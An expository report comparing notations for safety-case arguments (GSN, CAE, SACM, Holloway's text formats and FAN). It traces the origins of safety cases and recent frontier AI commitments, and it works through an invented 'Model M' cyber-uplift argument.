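# Structured notations for safety-case arguments that non-specialists can check

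## What a safety case argues and what an outsider can check

A safety case is a document that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and someone else (a regulator, a customer, a board of directors) decides whether to accept it. The safety case for a railway signalling system might begin with the claim that the system is acceptably safe on a particular line, divide that claim into smaller ones about specific dangers, and attach test records or engineering analyses to the smallest. The author must also explain why this evidence supports the conclusion, because test records alone are not a safety case.

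Calling a system "safe enough" involves a value judgement, because somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper on applying safety cases to the most capable general-purpose AI models, uses the phrase interchangeably with saying that a system poses no unacceptable risk. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) assume that an outside body has already set the acceptable level of risk, taking the system's benefits into account. A reader can therefore agree with every step of a safety case and still object to the risk threshold it uses.

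### Origins

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Other industries adopted them later, sometimes after a disaster. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases to the regulator. Safety cases were attractive because a regulator could set a goal and make each operator explain how its own installation met it, instead of writing detailed rules for every installation. The paper lists carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that now use them.

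Safety cases also have a well-known failing, which is that some only confirm what everyone had already decided. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety". The Royal Air Force's Nimrod had a recent safety case of this kind when one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review (2009), concluded that the people who produced the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Many hazards in the case were still marked "open" when the contractor handed it over. Any careful reader could have seen that, but it took an engineer to recognise that a hot-air duct ran too close to places where fuel could collect.

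Researchers began seriously applying safety cases to frontier AI around 2024, but Feakins and colleagues argue that they left out part of the practice. Safety engineers maintain a safety case from the first design decisions until the system retires, while the AI papers mostly defend a single decision to deploy, citing tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights without crashes are only a small part of the case for its safety. This criticism fits the template by Goemans and colleagues, who say they focus on deployment decisions. It fits less well with what AI companies began to promise in the autumn of 2026.

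### Who asks for safety cases, and who has to judge them

OpenAI wrote in its 28 September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that it should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

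卜 describes the review procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report on OpenAI's post about its training safety guidelines. A second person writes a dissent that identifies holes in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the document, and auditors get enough access to verify it. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI itself says the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the list of measures but doubted that all of them together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

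By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had put this aspiration into practice by introducing safety cases. A model had to pass a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and from there to release. A committee of the board may oversee these decisions.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. Under it, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and a board committee that oversees the reports. The National Law Review observed in *Trump's AI Accord* that the accord neither identifies the auditors nor sets technical standards for what they must test. The Cato Institute viewed the arrangement more favourably in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier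 AI Is an Innovative Solution*, partly because the public and the courts could rely on the judgement of a technically competent auditor. How far they can rely on it is uncertain, since the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of safety evidence before release and of independent verification of safety claims. The committee wants a regulator that can require such verification, and wants developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their claims, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* report. The committee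 also says that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society accepts. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed letting independent experts assess how well companies manage their risks, as IBTimes UK reported in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

The readers of a safety case are company directors, ministers and their officials, auditors with general training in controls, and eventually citizens and judges. Few of them have ever tested a language model's hacking skill. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that even an expert outsider cannot currently confirm that the tested system is the one in use, or that the published transcript of the tests is complete.

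### Claim, evidence, warrant, defeater

The common notations for safety cases draw heavily on the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin thought that the logicians' division of arguments into premises and conclusion hid the different roles that premises play. In his best-known example, someone states that Harry is a British subject and, when asked for grounds, answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. The listener may accept that fact and still wonder how it bears on nationality, so the speaker supplies the rule that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject.

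Toulmin called the rule the warrant. The warrant is supported by its backing, in this case the nationality statutes of the time. The word "presumably" before the conclusion shows how strongly the warrant supports it, and a rebuttal states the exceptions, such as both of Harry's parents being aliens.

Writers of safety cases kept most of this and changed some of the names:

- A **claim** is a statement, either true or false, that the author wants the reader to accept.
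- **Evidence** is a test result, analysis, record or expert judgement in support of a claim.
- A **warrant** is the statement that says why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim above it.
- A **defeater** is a statement that, if true, gives a reason to stop accepting a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. It reaches further than Toulmin's rebuttal, which concerns exceptions to the warrant.

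Goemans and colleagues give an example from AI. A developer claims that a system is poor at discovering software vulnerabilities, and the evidence is that it failed a suite of vulnerability-discovery tasks. The warrant is that the suite and the test conditions are representative of the real world. They write the warrant as a "side-claim" next to the step it supports, so a critic can attack it separately from the test score.

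*A Primer on Argument Assessment* (Holloway and Wasson, 2021), a guide by two engineers from NASA and the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, describes the same parts in terms of what the audience believes. A premise is something the author thinks the audience already believes, the conclusion is what the author wants the audience to believe, and the reasoning is the author's explanation of why the premises should lead the audience to that conclusion. In a long argument, most statements are subclaims, each of which is the conclusion of the step below it and a premise of the step above.

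### Does it follow, are the reasons there, are the premises true

Suppose Toulmin's speaker had said only that Harry was born in Bermuda and is therefore a British subject. A critic who knows no nationality law can still ask whether the speaker has stated all the reasons, and notice that the rule linking birth in Bermuda to being a British subject is missing.

Once the speaker adds the rule, the critic can ask whether the conclusion follows. If the rule is that everyone born in Bermuda is a British subject, the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Logicians call such a step valid. If the rule is only that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, the step is reasonable but not valid.

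The critic needs birth records and legal advice to check whether the premises are true. If Harry turns out to have been born in Baltimore, the argument is still valid but proves nothing about his nationality. Logicians call an argument sound only if it is valid and its premises are true.

In everyday usage, people say "valid" when they mean that an argument is good. The definition of a safety case that Feakins and colleagues quote from the assurance literature calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case", presumably in that everyday sense. Few safety arguments are logically valid at every step. No run of successful tests makes failure impossible, so the steps nearest the evidence usually support their conclusions only to some degree. Steps higher up, where the author splits a claim into parts, can be logically valid.

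Holloway and Wasson ask whether an argument is cogent, rather than whether it is valid. An argument is cogent if it rationally justifies belief in its conclusion to the required standard of confidence. They propose four questions for checking a single step: Is the syntax proper? Are the premises acceptable? Is the reasoning acceptable? Is saying "yes" to the conclusion justified?

Holloway and Wasson regard syntax as the mainly objective part of an assessment, so two assessors should reach the same result on it. It covers, for example, whether there is a single conclusion, whether the reasoning is stated at all, and whether every term without a well-known meaning is defined. Checking that a reference points to the current version of a document counts as syntax, because an assessor can do it without knowing what the document contains, but judging whether a definition is the right one does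 not. They claim only that this exact procedure is suitable for trial, not that anyone has applied it to a real project.

A careful outsider can often spot missing reasons in a safety case and, once those reasons are stated in plain words, can often tell whether the conclusion follows. To find out whether the premises are true, the outsider has to rely on people who can inspect the system and its tests.

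### Two kinds of non-specialist

In this report, a non-specialist is a careful reader without expertise in the system or its tests. An inspector who has spent twenty years reading safety-case diagrams for nuclear plants but is new to language models lacks only subject knowledge. A company director may also not know what the boxes and arrows in the diagrams mean.

The template by Goemans and colleagues shows the difference. They drew it in CAE (Claims, Arguments, Evidence), which they consider visually simpler than its main rival, GSN (Goal Structuring Notation), to help readers new to both notations. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance and law, then objected that a claim about novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining the connection. Whether or not the omission does much harm, spotting it took fluency in the notation but no knowledge of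 hacking, so the director would first have to learn that an argument belongs there.

So a change that makes a safety case easier for the director may not help the inspector. Readers of plain prose don't need to learn a notation, but they still need to understand the subject matter.

### The Model M argument

The following argument is invented. Model M, product P and the tests do not exist, and the example is deliberately small. The developer writes:

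> Model M in product P gives a novice no substantial help with a serious cyberattack (C0). Either of two reasons is enough to establish this. One is that M lacks the skill (C1). Our evidence is that it solved 2 of 20 proxy tasks (E1). The other is that P's filter blocks harmful requests (C2). Our evidence is that it blocked 970 of 1,000 test requests (E2). We tested the same versions that we have deployed (A1).

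C stands for claim, E for evidence and A for assumption. There are six labelled statements, plus the developer's remark that either C1 or C2 is enough. A proxy task is a test that stands in for a real activity nobody can test directly. For example, a developer cannot test a model on a working power grid, so it gives the model an exercise instead. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

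Goemans and colleagues call the reasoning behind C1 an inability argument, meaning that the system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. C2 is closer to what they call a control argument, meaning that the safeguards in place prevent the system from doing it.

Their own template argues only from inability, and at much greater length. It starts from the claim that there is no unacceptable cyber risk and separates conventional attacks from novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In one, the system helps a technical non-expert find or exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would. The developer then picks proxy tasks for discovery and for exploitation, argues that they are good proxies, and measures the system on them in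 several set-ups. The results have to show that the system does not make an attacker as capable as one in the next tier up. In the Model M argument, C1 and E1 take the place of all these steps.

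## Diagram notations: GSN and CAE

A reader of the Model M argument has to sort its sentences into claims, evidence and an assumption, and then work out which supports which. This takes a minute with six labelled statements, but it can take up much of the review of a long safety report. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) volunteers who maintain GSN, likens the task to industrial archaeology. Whoever draws a diagram does this sorting for the reader, putting each statement in a shape that shows what kind of statement it is and drawing lines between each claim and its support.

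### York's claim for GSN

Researchers at the University of York began developing GSN in the early 1990s, and Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and other companies tried it. The researchers had first applied Toulmin's scheme directly to industrial safety cases, but engineers wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. So the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with a software engineering technique for breaking a system's goals into smaller ones. This is presumably why GSN users call a claim a "goal" and an item of evidence a "solution".

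The group gives its own account of what GSN achieved in *The Goal Structuring Notation*, which the University of York submitted in about 2013 to Britain's national assessment of university research. According to the submission, safety cases before GSN relied almost entirely on narrative text, which was unclear, badly structured and hard to understand. York says that it built GSN to tackle these problems, and that safety cases became clearer and more rigorous as a result.

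A university writes such a submission to show that its research has had effects outside the university, and most of York's evidence is about how widely GSN is used. For example, 75% of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, according to a company that sells software for drawing the diagrams. As evidence that users benefited, York cites a conference paper co-written by Tim Kelly, who had defined the GSN method in his doctoral thesis at York. The submission reports no test of whether readers understand an argument better as a diagram than as prose, so the claim that GSN cured the obscurity of prose safety cases is its developers' own. SCSC is more cautious, saying only that GSN can improve comprehension and that using it does not make an argument true.

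### The symbols of GSN

GSN has six shapes, a marker for unfinished parts and two kinds of arrow. The examples below paraphrase SCSC's own, several of which come from an invented argument about a factory press.

| Element | Shape | What the author writes in it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim | The press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below relate to the goal above | Argument by addressing all identified operating hazards |
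| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Inspection report |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A definition, or a reference to background information | Press design |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The hazard list includes every credible hazard |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | Why the author chose this goal or strategy | An industry standard permits this approach |
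| Undeveloped marker | Hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | Nothing | The author has not yet supported this goal |

The "supported by" arrow has a solid head and runs from a claim down to its support, so someone who takes it to mean "therefore" will read the diagram backwards. The "in context of" arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification.

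In the press example, the top goal has two strategies beneath it, one about hazards and one about compliance with safety standards. The hazard strategy has a goal for each identified hazard, such as an operator's hands getting trapped in the drive machinery. The claims supporting that goal are that a safety cage surrounds the motor and belts, and that the press stops if anyone tampers with the cage. The circle at the bottom refers to an inspection report. A reader who has never seen a factory press can follow this argument and notice that the hazard strategy covers only the hazards somebody identified.

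A context or assumption applies to everything below the element it is attached to, so the author need not repeat it. A justification applies only to its own element.

### Rules for a well-formed GSN diagram

Some of SCSC's rules concern wording and others concern the arrows:

- Each goal contains a single claim, written as a sentence with a subject and a verb. A solution is only a noun phrase, because it refers to evidence and claims nothing itself.
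- Every element has an identifier that no other element in the same part of the argument shares. Identifiers were optional before the 2021 version, according to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021).
- A "supported by" arrow may run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution. From a strategy it may run only to a goal.
- No goal may support itself, even through a long chain of other goals. A goal may, however, support several different goals above it.
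- If the author started from a reusable pattern, the finished diagram must not contain blanks or unresolved choices from that pattern. (There is an exception for repetitive arguments, where the author can supply a table of values to fill the blanks.)

When arrows connect a goal to several goals beneath it, the author is asserting that the lower goals are together enough to establish the one above. SCSC calls this combination indivisible, meaning that a single arrow is not a separate argument. Likewise, a goal with two strategies beneath it needs both.

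### The Model M argument in GSN

In the layout below, indentation takes the place of the arrows' length and direction. S1 is a new label, for the strategy.

```
Goal C0: Model M in product P gives a novice no substantial
         help with a serious cyberattack
    in context of   Assumption A1: The tested versions are
                    the deployed versions
    supported by    Strategy S1: Argument by lack of skill
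                    and by filtering
        supported by    Goal C1: M lacks the skill
            supported by    Solution E1: Proxy-task results
                            (2 of 20 solved)
        supported by    Goal C2: P's filter blocks harmful requests
            supported by    Solution E2: Filter test results
                            (970 of 1,000 blocked)
```

A reader can see at once that E1 is unrelated to the filter and that no evidence supports A1. Because A1 is attached to the top goal, it applies to both sets of tests. If the developer had updated the filter after testing it, the reader would know which parts of the argument to question.

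But the drawing leaves out the developer's point that either C1 or C2 was enough. Under GSN's rules, it means that the argument needs both. If a new test showed that M does have the skill, a reader of the prose would know that the developer could still rely on the filter, while a reader of the diagram would conclude that C0 had lost its support.

GSN's core notation has no symbol to show that either of two reasons is sufficient on its own. The author could write "either is enough" in the strategy, but SCSC advises that it should be possible to delete every strategy without affecting the logic, and deleting this one would turn "either" into "both". GSN has a diamond that can be labelled "1 of 2", but it is for reusable patterns, where it marks a choice somebody has yet to make.

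### Why a GSN strategy is not a warrant

A strategy sits between a claim and its support, where a warrant would naturally go. SCSC says that it describes the inference and explains how the lower goals support the upper one. In practice, it may explain very little. S1 above follows SCSC's recommendation to open with a phrase such as "Argument by" or "Argument across", but it gives no reason why lack of skill or filtering should keep a novice from getting help.

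SCSC compares a strategy to the note a mathematician writes between two lines of working, such as "Divide both sides by y". I think the example also shows, unintentionally, that a strategy can leave out a condition it depends on, because the note omits the requirement that y is not zero.

 The note names the operation, and the missing condition is what a critic would want to check.

An author can still record a warrant in GSN, either in an assumption or justification attached to the strategy or in an additional goal, but no rule requires any of these. The author may also leave out the strategy, although SCSC points out that, logically, there is always one. The author should not put a claim inside the strategy, because the goals below cannot properly support it there.

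The gap is widest next to the evidence. A strategy can lead only to goals, so there can be no strategy between C1 and E1. The arrow between them means that the test results are enough to establish that M lacks the skill, and the author need not say why. SCSC's advice on good practice helps here. The goal directly above a solution should state only what the evidence shows, and anything the author wants to claim about how the evidence supports the argument should have a goal of its own. Under this advice, the left-hand branch of the Model M argument becomes:

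```
Goal C1: M lacks the skill
    supported by    Goal C1a: M solved 2 of the 20 proxy tasks
        supported by    Solution E1: Proxy-task test report
    supported by    Goal C1b: A model with the skill would have
                    solved more than 2 of these tasks
        (undeveloped)
```

A reader who knows nothing about hacking can confirm that C1 now follows from C1a and C1b, and can see that C1b has no support. Judging whether C1b is true takes someone who knows the tasks. Both versions of the branch obey the rules, though, and an author in a hurry will draw the shorter one.

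### CAE and its argument node

Adelard, a London safety consultancy, developed CAE. The company's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes just three kinds of node, for claims, arguments and evidence. An argument node describes the approach that supports a claim, and an evidence node refers to a report or other document, usually with a summary. CAE has no separate shape for context, so definitions and scope go in the text of the claim.

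CAE diagrams usually show claims as ovals and evidence as rectangles. In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim, and an oval holds an assumption or justification. An inspector used to GSN could therefore mistake CAE claims for assumptions.

Adelard's description has far fewer rules than the GSN standard. It requires that claims be true or false and that each have some support, which may be other claims, argument nodes or evidence. The Model M argument could look like this, with W0, W1 and W2 as labels for the argument nodes:

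```
Claim C0: Model M in product P gives a novice no substantial
          help with a serious cyberattack
    Argument W0: Either reason alone is enough
        Claim C1: M lacks the skill
            Argument W1: (no reason given)
                Evidence E1: Proxy-task results (2 of 20 solved)
                Claim A1: The tested versions are
                          the deployed versions
        Claim C2: P's filter blocks harmful requests
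            Argument W2: (no reason given)
                Evidence E2: Filter test results
                             (970 of 1,000 blocked)
                Claim A1 (as above)
```

This diagram has a place for the words "either reason alone is enough", in W0, but they are ordinary text, and the lines would look the same if the argument needed both claims. A1 is now a claim with nothing beneath it. It belongs under W1 and W2 because each set of test results is relevant only if the developer tested the deployed version. Under W0, it would look like a third reason that was enough by itself.

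The empty nodes W1 and W2 are the most useful part of the drawing because they give the developer a place to write reasons that a reader can disagree with. Evidence in CAE can support an argument node, which holds the reason, where GSN has only an arrow. To fill W1, the developer would have to write something like "because a model with the skill would have solved more than 2 of these tasks". For W2, the reason might be "because real attackers' requests resemble the test requests".

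Adelard calls the argument node in CAE optional. An author may link a claim directly to its support if the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well. One of Adelard's two examples of an argument node, "argue by considering safety of subsystems", only names a way of dividing the claim, as a GSN strategy does. The other gives a reason, namely that the wiring conforms to electrical standards. The notations therefore differ less than their names suggest. CAE offers a better place for the warrant, but the author can leave the node empty or remove it.

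Feakins and colleagues object that in the CAE template for frontier AI, a claim about novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. Adelard's description of CAE permits such a link for a suitable audience, but a ministerial official seems unlikely to be one. Later users of CAE have tried to make the steps in an argument more regular. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) offers a set of standard blocks, and some users add a side-warrant that states the conditions under which a step holds.

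### Faults a reader can see in the drawing

SCSC recommends that reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check its form, then ask whether the author has explained enough, and only then criticise its substance. The later steps take more knowledge of the system. Checking the form takes hardly any, and software can do part of it. Someone who has learned the shapes can look for these faults in a GSN diagram:

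- A goal has nothing beneath it and no undeveloped marker, so the reader cannot tell whether the author forgot it or considers it obvious.
- A piece of evidence, or a whole group of goals, has no connection to the top goal.
- The arrows form a circle. For example, "the filter is reliable" rests on "the log of missed requests is complete", which in turn rests on "the filter is reliable".
- A goal is not a statement. "Filter testing" cannot be true or false. A related fault is two claims in one box, because evidence for one of them can look like evidence for both.
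- A strategy describes the system instead of the argument. SCSC's example is "Interlocks used", which it would reword as "Argument by appeal to the use of interlocks".
- Evidence appears as context. SCSC shows a claim about a failure rate with the failure analysis attached as background information, although the analysis is what is supposed to prove the claim.
- Evidence hangs from a claim with no explanation of the connection. In one of SCSC's examples, the claim is that a plant meets a requirement for several layers of protection, and the only thing beneath it is a circle containing the words "Plant design".

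A program can easily find the first three, which can be hard to spot by eye when a diagram covers many pages. Finding the others requires someone to read the words. A program that follows arrows also misses circular reasoning when the two claims are worded differently. If "M lacks the skill" rests on "M is not capable of this", the arrows form no loop, but the argument is circular because both claims mean the same thing.

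Readers without expertise can also find problems in the wording. SCSC lists terms that mean little until the author defines them, such as "appropriate", "effective" and "normal". "Substantial" and "serious" in C0 have the same problem, since neither drawing defines them. SCSC also warns against claims that are stronger than their support. C2 is the claim that the filter blocks harmful requests, but the results directly below it show that 30 of 1,000 got through.

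A diagram can pass every check of its form and still be worthless. SCSC gives the example of arguing that a system is safe because the sky is blue. In GSN, both claims can be written as well-formed goals, with the second drawn as support for the first. To reject the argument, a reader has to consider whether the second claim supports the first.

### Exchanging diagrams between tools

An auditor who receives a safety case as a picture can read it but cannot easily run checks on it. If it arrives as a file from the developer's drawing software, the auditor may need the same software. The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards body, addresses this with the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM. A metamodel specifies what kinds of element a file may contain and how they may connect.

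Software that conforms to the mandatory part of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM) must be able to import and export safety cases in a shared XML format, a structured text format that programs can read. OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel* explains that the file stores claims, references to evidence and the links between them as separate items. OMG treats the structure of the argument, like the claims, as something the safety case's author asserts. In a SACM file, a link that a drawing shows only as a line, such as "the test results support claim C1", is therefore a statement that can be false and that a program can list for a reviewer.

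*Isabelle/SACM*, from the University of York, which helped to write SACM, describes it as unifying GSN, CAE and other notations. It does so only loosely. In version 2.3, OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases* is a non-binding annex that refers the reader to other websites for how GSN and CAE elements translate. SACM is also poorly suited to showing directly to a company director. *Metamodel-driven development of an assurance case notation* (Selviandro, 2021) noted that version 2.0 had no drawing symbols, though the current specification includes some. OMG published a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026, but software must still follow version 2.3, from October 2023, to claim conformance.

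## Text notations: structured prose, tables and FAN

A company director who has never seen a GSN or CAE diagram could read the argument as text instead, as long as the text still showed which statements support which. C. Michael Holloway, the NASA engineer who co-wrote the primer on argument assessment, has been designing such text formats since 2008. The most developed is the Friendly Argument Notation (FAN), which uses ordinary sentences introduced by a few fixed phrases, such as "believing" and "to these premises".

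### Holloway's five formats

In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), Holloway wrote that diagrams probably help people who like pictures, but that people who prefer words, as he does, may find them confusing or at least unappealing. He pointed out that lawyers and philosophers spend their careers on complicated arguments and write nearly all of them in prose. However, people who prefer words may not understand an argument any better in words.

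Holloway took one GSN argument, about a control system with three hazards, and rewrote it in five text formats. Applied to the claim that Model M lacks the skill, they look roughly like this:

| Format | The claim that M lacks the skill |
| --- | --- |
| Normal prose | M lacks the skill, because it solved only 2 of 20 proxy tasks. |
| Structured prose | We make the **claim** that M lacks the skill. The **evidence** is that M solved 2 of 20 proxy tasks. |
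| Outline | Claim 1.1: M lacks the skill. Evidence 1.1: Proxy-task results. |
| Mathematical proof | 1. M solved 2 of 20 proxy tasks (test report). 2. A model with the skill would have solved more (no reason given). 3. M lacks the skill (from 1 and 2). |
| LISP style, after the programming language | `(claim LacksSkill (evidence ProxyTasks))` |

Structured prose and the outline use GSN's categories, so, like GSN, they let the author move from evidence to a claim without explaining how the evidence supports it. The proof format is stricter because it requires a reason beside every line. The LISP version is easier for programs to process than for directors to read.

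Holloway's own proof shows why numbered reasons are useful. Its last line concludes that engineers have dealt with all three hazards, but the reasons beside it cite only the lines about the second and third. This is surely a slip, since the proof has a line about the first hazard, and anyone can find the mistake by matching the numbers. His prose version also has a slip, which is much easier to miss. It says that all identified hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated", where he evidently meant "eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". As written, the claim is true of any identified hazard, whatever the engineers did about it.

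Holloway had not evaluated any of the formats. He thought a fair comparison would be very hard to design, partly because someone would have to decide whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince people of something true or to convince them of something false. He still predicted that safety engineers would eventually rely mainly on text and use diagrams only as an aid, though the 2024 frontier AI template by Goemans and colleagues is a diagram.

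### The monograph and the table

Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, worked out two formats in more detail. The first, the monograph, has four parts. It opens with the main conclusion and any assumptions that apply throughout, then lists all the subclaims with indentation to show their levels. The argument for each subclaim follows, starting from the bottom, and a glossary comes last. Part of the Model M argument would read:

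```
We argue that Model M in product P gives a novice no substantial
help with a serious cyberattack because M lacks the skill or P's
filter blocks harmful requests. We assume that the tested versions
are the deployed versions.
```

M lacks the skill (C1)
Based on examination of the proxy-task results, we conclude that
M lacks the skill.
```

The second format keeps the other three parts but puts the argument itself in a table:

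| Label | Conclusion | Argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | M lacks the skill | Based on the proxy-task results (2 of 20 solved) |
| C2 | P's filter blocks harmful requests | Based on the filter test results (970 of 1,000 blocked) |
| C0 | Model M in product P gives a novice no substantial help with a serious cyberattack | Follows from C1 or from C2 |

A reader who already accepts a conclusion can skip the cell beside it. Both formats have one template with a warrant ("By applying...") and one without. They can also express alternatives, which the GSN version of the Model M argument lost. The writer argues each alternative separately, puts "OR" between them and states how many must hold.

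Heavner and Holloway recommend the monograph for readers who know little about the system. They cite psychological studies in which such readers learned more from texts that spelled everything out, while readers with background knowledge benefited from filling in gaps. They list the subclaims from the top down and then argue them from the bottom up because, in other studies, readers apparently solved problems better when the outline and the text were in different orders. But solving problems about a text is only loosely related to noticing that a safety argument is bad, and a busy official may find the change of order annoying. Heavner and Holloway do not claim that either format is better.

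Their advice about repetition seems more useful for a safety case. They recommend stating each assumption once, at the highest level where it applies, because repeating it may make readers more confident in the system than they should be.

### How FAN works

Holloway introduced FAN in *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)* (2020), hoping to stay closer to the traditional vocabulary of argument than existing notations and to require less computer science. The current version is the one that Holloway (2023) describes in *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*. It has five basic parts:

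| Part | What the author writes | Keyphrase that introduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion | The statement the audience should come to believe | believing |
| Reasoning | Why the premises should lead the audience to believe it | is justified by applying, *or* is required by applying |
| Premise | A statement the author thinks the audience believes | to these premises |
| Binding | What a term in the argument means or refers to | with |
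| Defeater | A statement that may stop the audience from believing the conclusion | unless |

Toulmin's argument about Harry fits almost exactly:

```
Believing
    Harry is a British subject
is justified by applying
    People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects
to these premises
    Harry was born in Bermuda
unless
    Both of Harry's parents are aliens
```

Each block starts with the conclusion, followed by the reasoning and then the premises. Optional bindings and defeaters come after the premises in either order, though a document may also open with a set of bindings. A longer argument is a series of blocks, in which a premise of one block can be the conclusion of another.

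The remaining rules are mostly about what may go in each place:

- A conclusion block holds a single statement. Someone who wants to argue that Sam may run for president and for governor of Virginia needs two blocks.
- Conclusions, premises and defeaters must all be capable of being true or false. "The test results report" is therefore not a premise. In GSN a circle may contain just the name of a report, but a FAN author has to write down what the report shows.
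- A keyphrase counts only at the beginning of a piece of text, and FAN ignores anything after it in the same piece. "With these bindings" works because the last two words are decoration. But if a critic types an objection on the same line as "unless", the objection has no effect.
- Any term with a binding has to stand out wherever it appears, for example in angle brackets. A binding applies to the whole document, so the author cannot define a term one way in the first block and another way in the fifth.
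- Any statement can end with a label in curly brackets, and the author can then use the label in place of the statement. This prevents the kind of slip in Holloway's prose version, where a claim changed its meaning when he restated it.

One of the document's exercises shows how much a reader can check without understanding the subject. Its conclusion is that at least twelve people are "lapidroids". Each of its three premises is about four people with some odd opinion, and the defeater is that all three premises refer to the same four people. The text never defines a lapidroid, so readers can't judge whether the conclusion is true, but they can see that twelve comes from adding four three times and that the premises would no longer support that total if the defeater were true.

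Some faults that GSN's rules exclude are not against FAN's. There is no rule against circular arguments, or against using one label for two different statements. Another exercise gives the same label to a conclusion and to one of its premises and asks whether the text is valid FAN. (The answers are available from Holloway by email.)

### The 2023 changes

In the 2020 version, the word "is" introduced the reasoning, and every argument had to include it. Holloway changed both rules in 2023.

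He replaced "is" with a choice between "required" and "justified". Authors write "required" for steps they believe are logically valid and "justified" for the rest. The choice is only the author's assertion, but a reader can test it. If the developer wrote that M's test results *require* the conclusion that M lacks the skill, a reader could refute this by imagining a model that has the skill but happens to do badly on the tests.

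Holloway also added the keyphrases "is justified by these premises" and "is required by these premises", which let an author list the premises without giving any reasoning. Some deductive steps don't need any. In one exercise, for example, the premises are that a program is written in either Ada or Scheme and that it is not written in Scheme, and the conclusion is that it is written in Ada. In a "justified" step, though, the reasoning is usually the part people would disagree about, so a reviewer might sensibly insist on seeing it.

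### The Model M argument in FAN

Here is the whole argument in the 2023 version. A backslash at the end of a line means the statement continues on the next line.

```
With these bindings
    <substantial help> : raising a novice's chance of success \
        by 10 percentage points or more
    <serious cyberattack> : see the developer's risk policy

Believing
    Model M in product P gives a novice no <substantial help> with \
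        a <serious cyberattack> {C0}
is justified by applying
    Either premise alone is enough
to these premises
    M lacks the skill {C1}
    P's filter blocks harmful requests {C2}

Believing
    {C1}
is justified by these premises
    M solved 2 of the 20 proxy tasks {E1}
    The tested versions are the deployed versions {A1}

Believing
    {C2}
is justified by these premises
    The filter blocked 970 of the 1,000 test requests {E2}
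    {A1}
```

The figure of 10 percentage points is invented. To bind "substantial help", the developer has to write a definition to the right of the colon. The definition here concerns how much better a novice does with M's help, but the proxy tasks measured how many problems M could solve by itself, which is a problem for the argument. A director can see that these are different quantities without knowing how to carry out an attack.

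But FAN does not force the developer to bind the term. A binding may also just refer to another document, as the one for "serious cyberattack" does, and the reader then has to find the definition there. The brackets at least make it obvious that "novice" and "harmful" have no definition here.

The arguments for C1 and C2 use the implicit form because the developer gave no reasons. Both are valid FAN, and both read smoothly enough that a newcomer might not notice anything missing. With explicit reasoning, the argument for C1 could become:

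```
Believing
    {C1}
is justified by applying
    A model with the skill would have solved more than 2 of the tasks {W1}
to these premises
    M solved 2 of the 20 proxy tasks {E1}
    The tested versions are the deployed versions {A1}
```

Now the reader can ask why anyone should believe W1, and the developer can answer in a new block that begins with "Believing {W1}".

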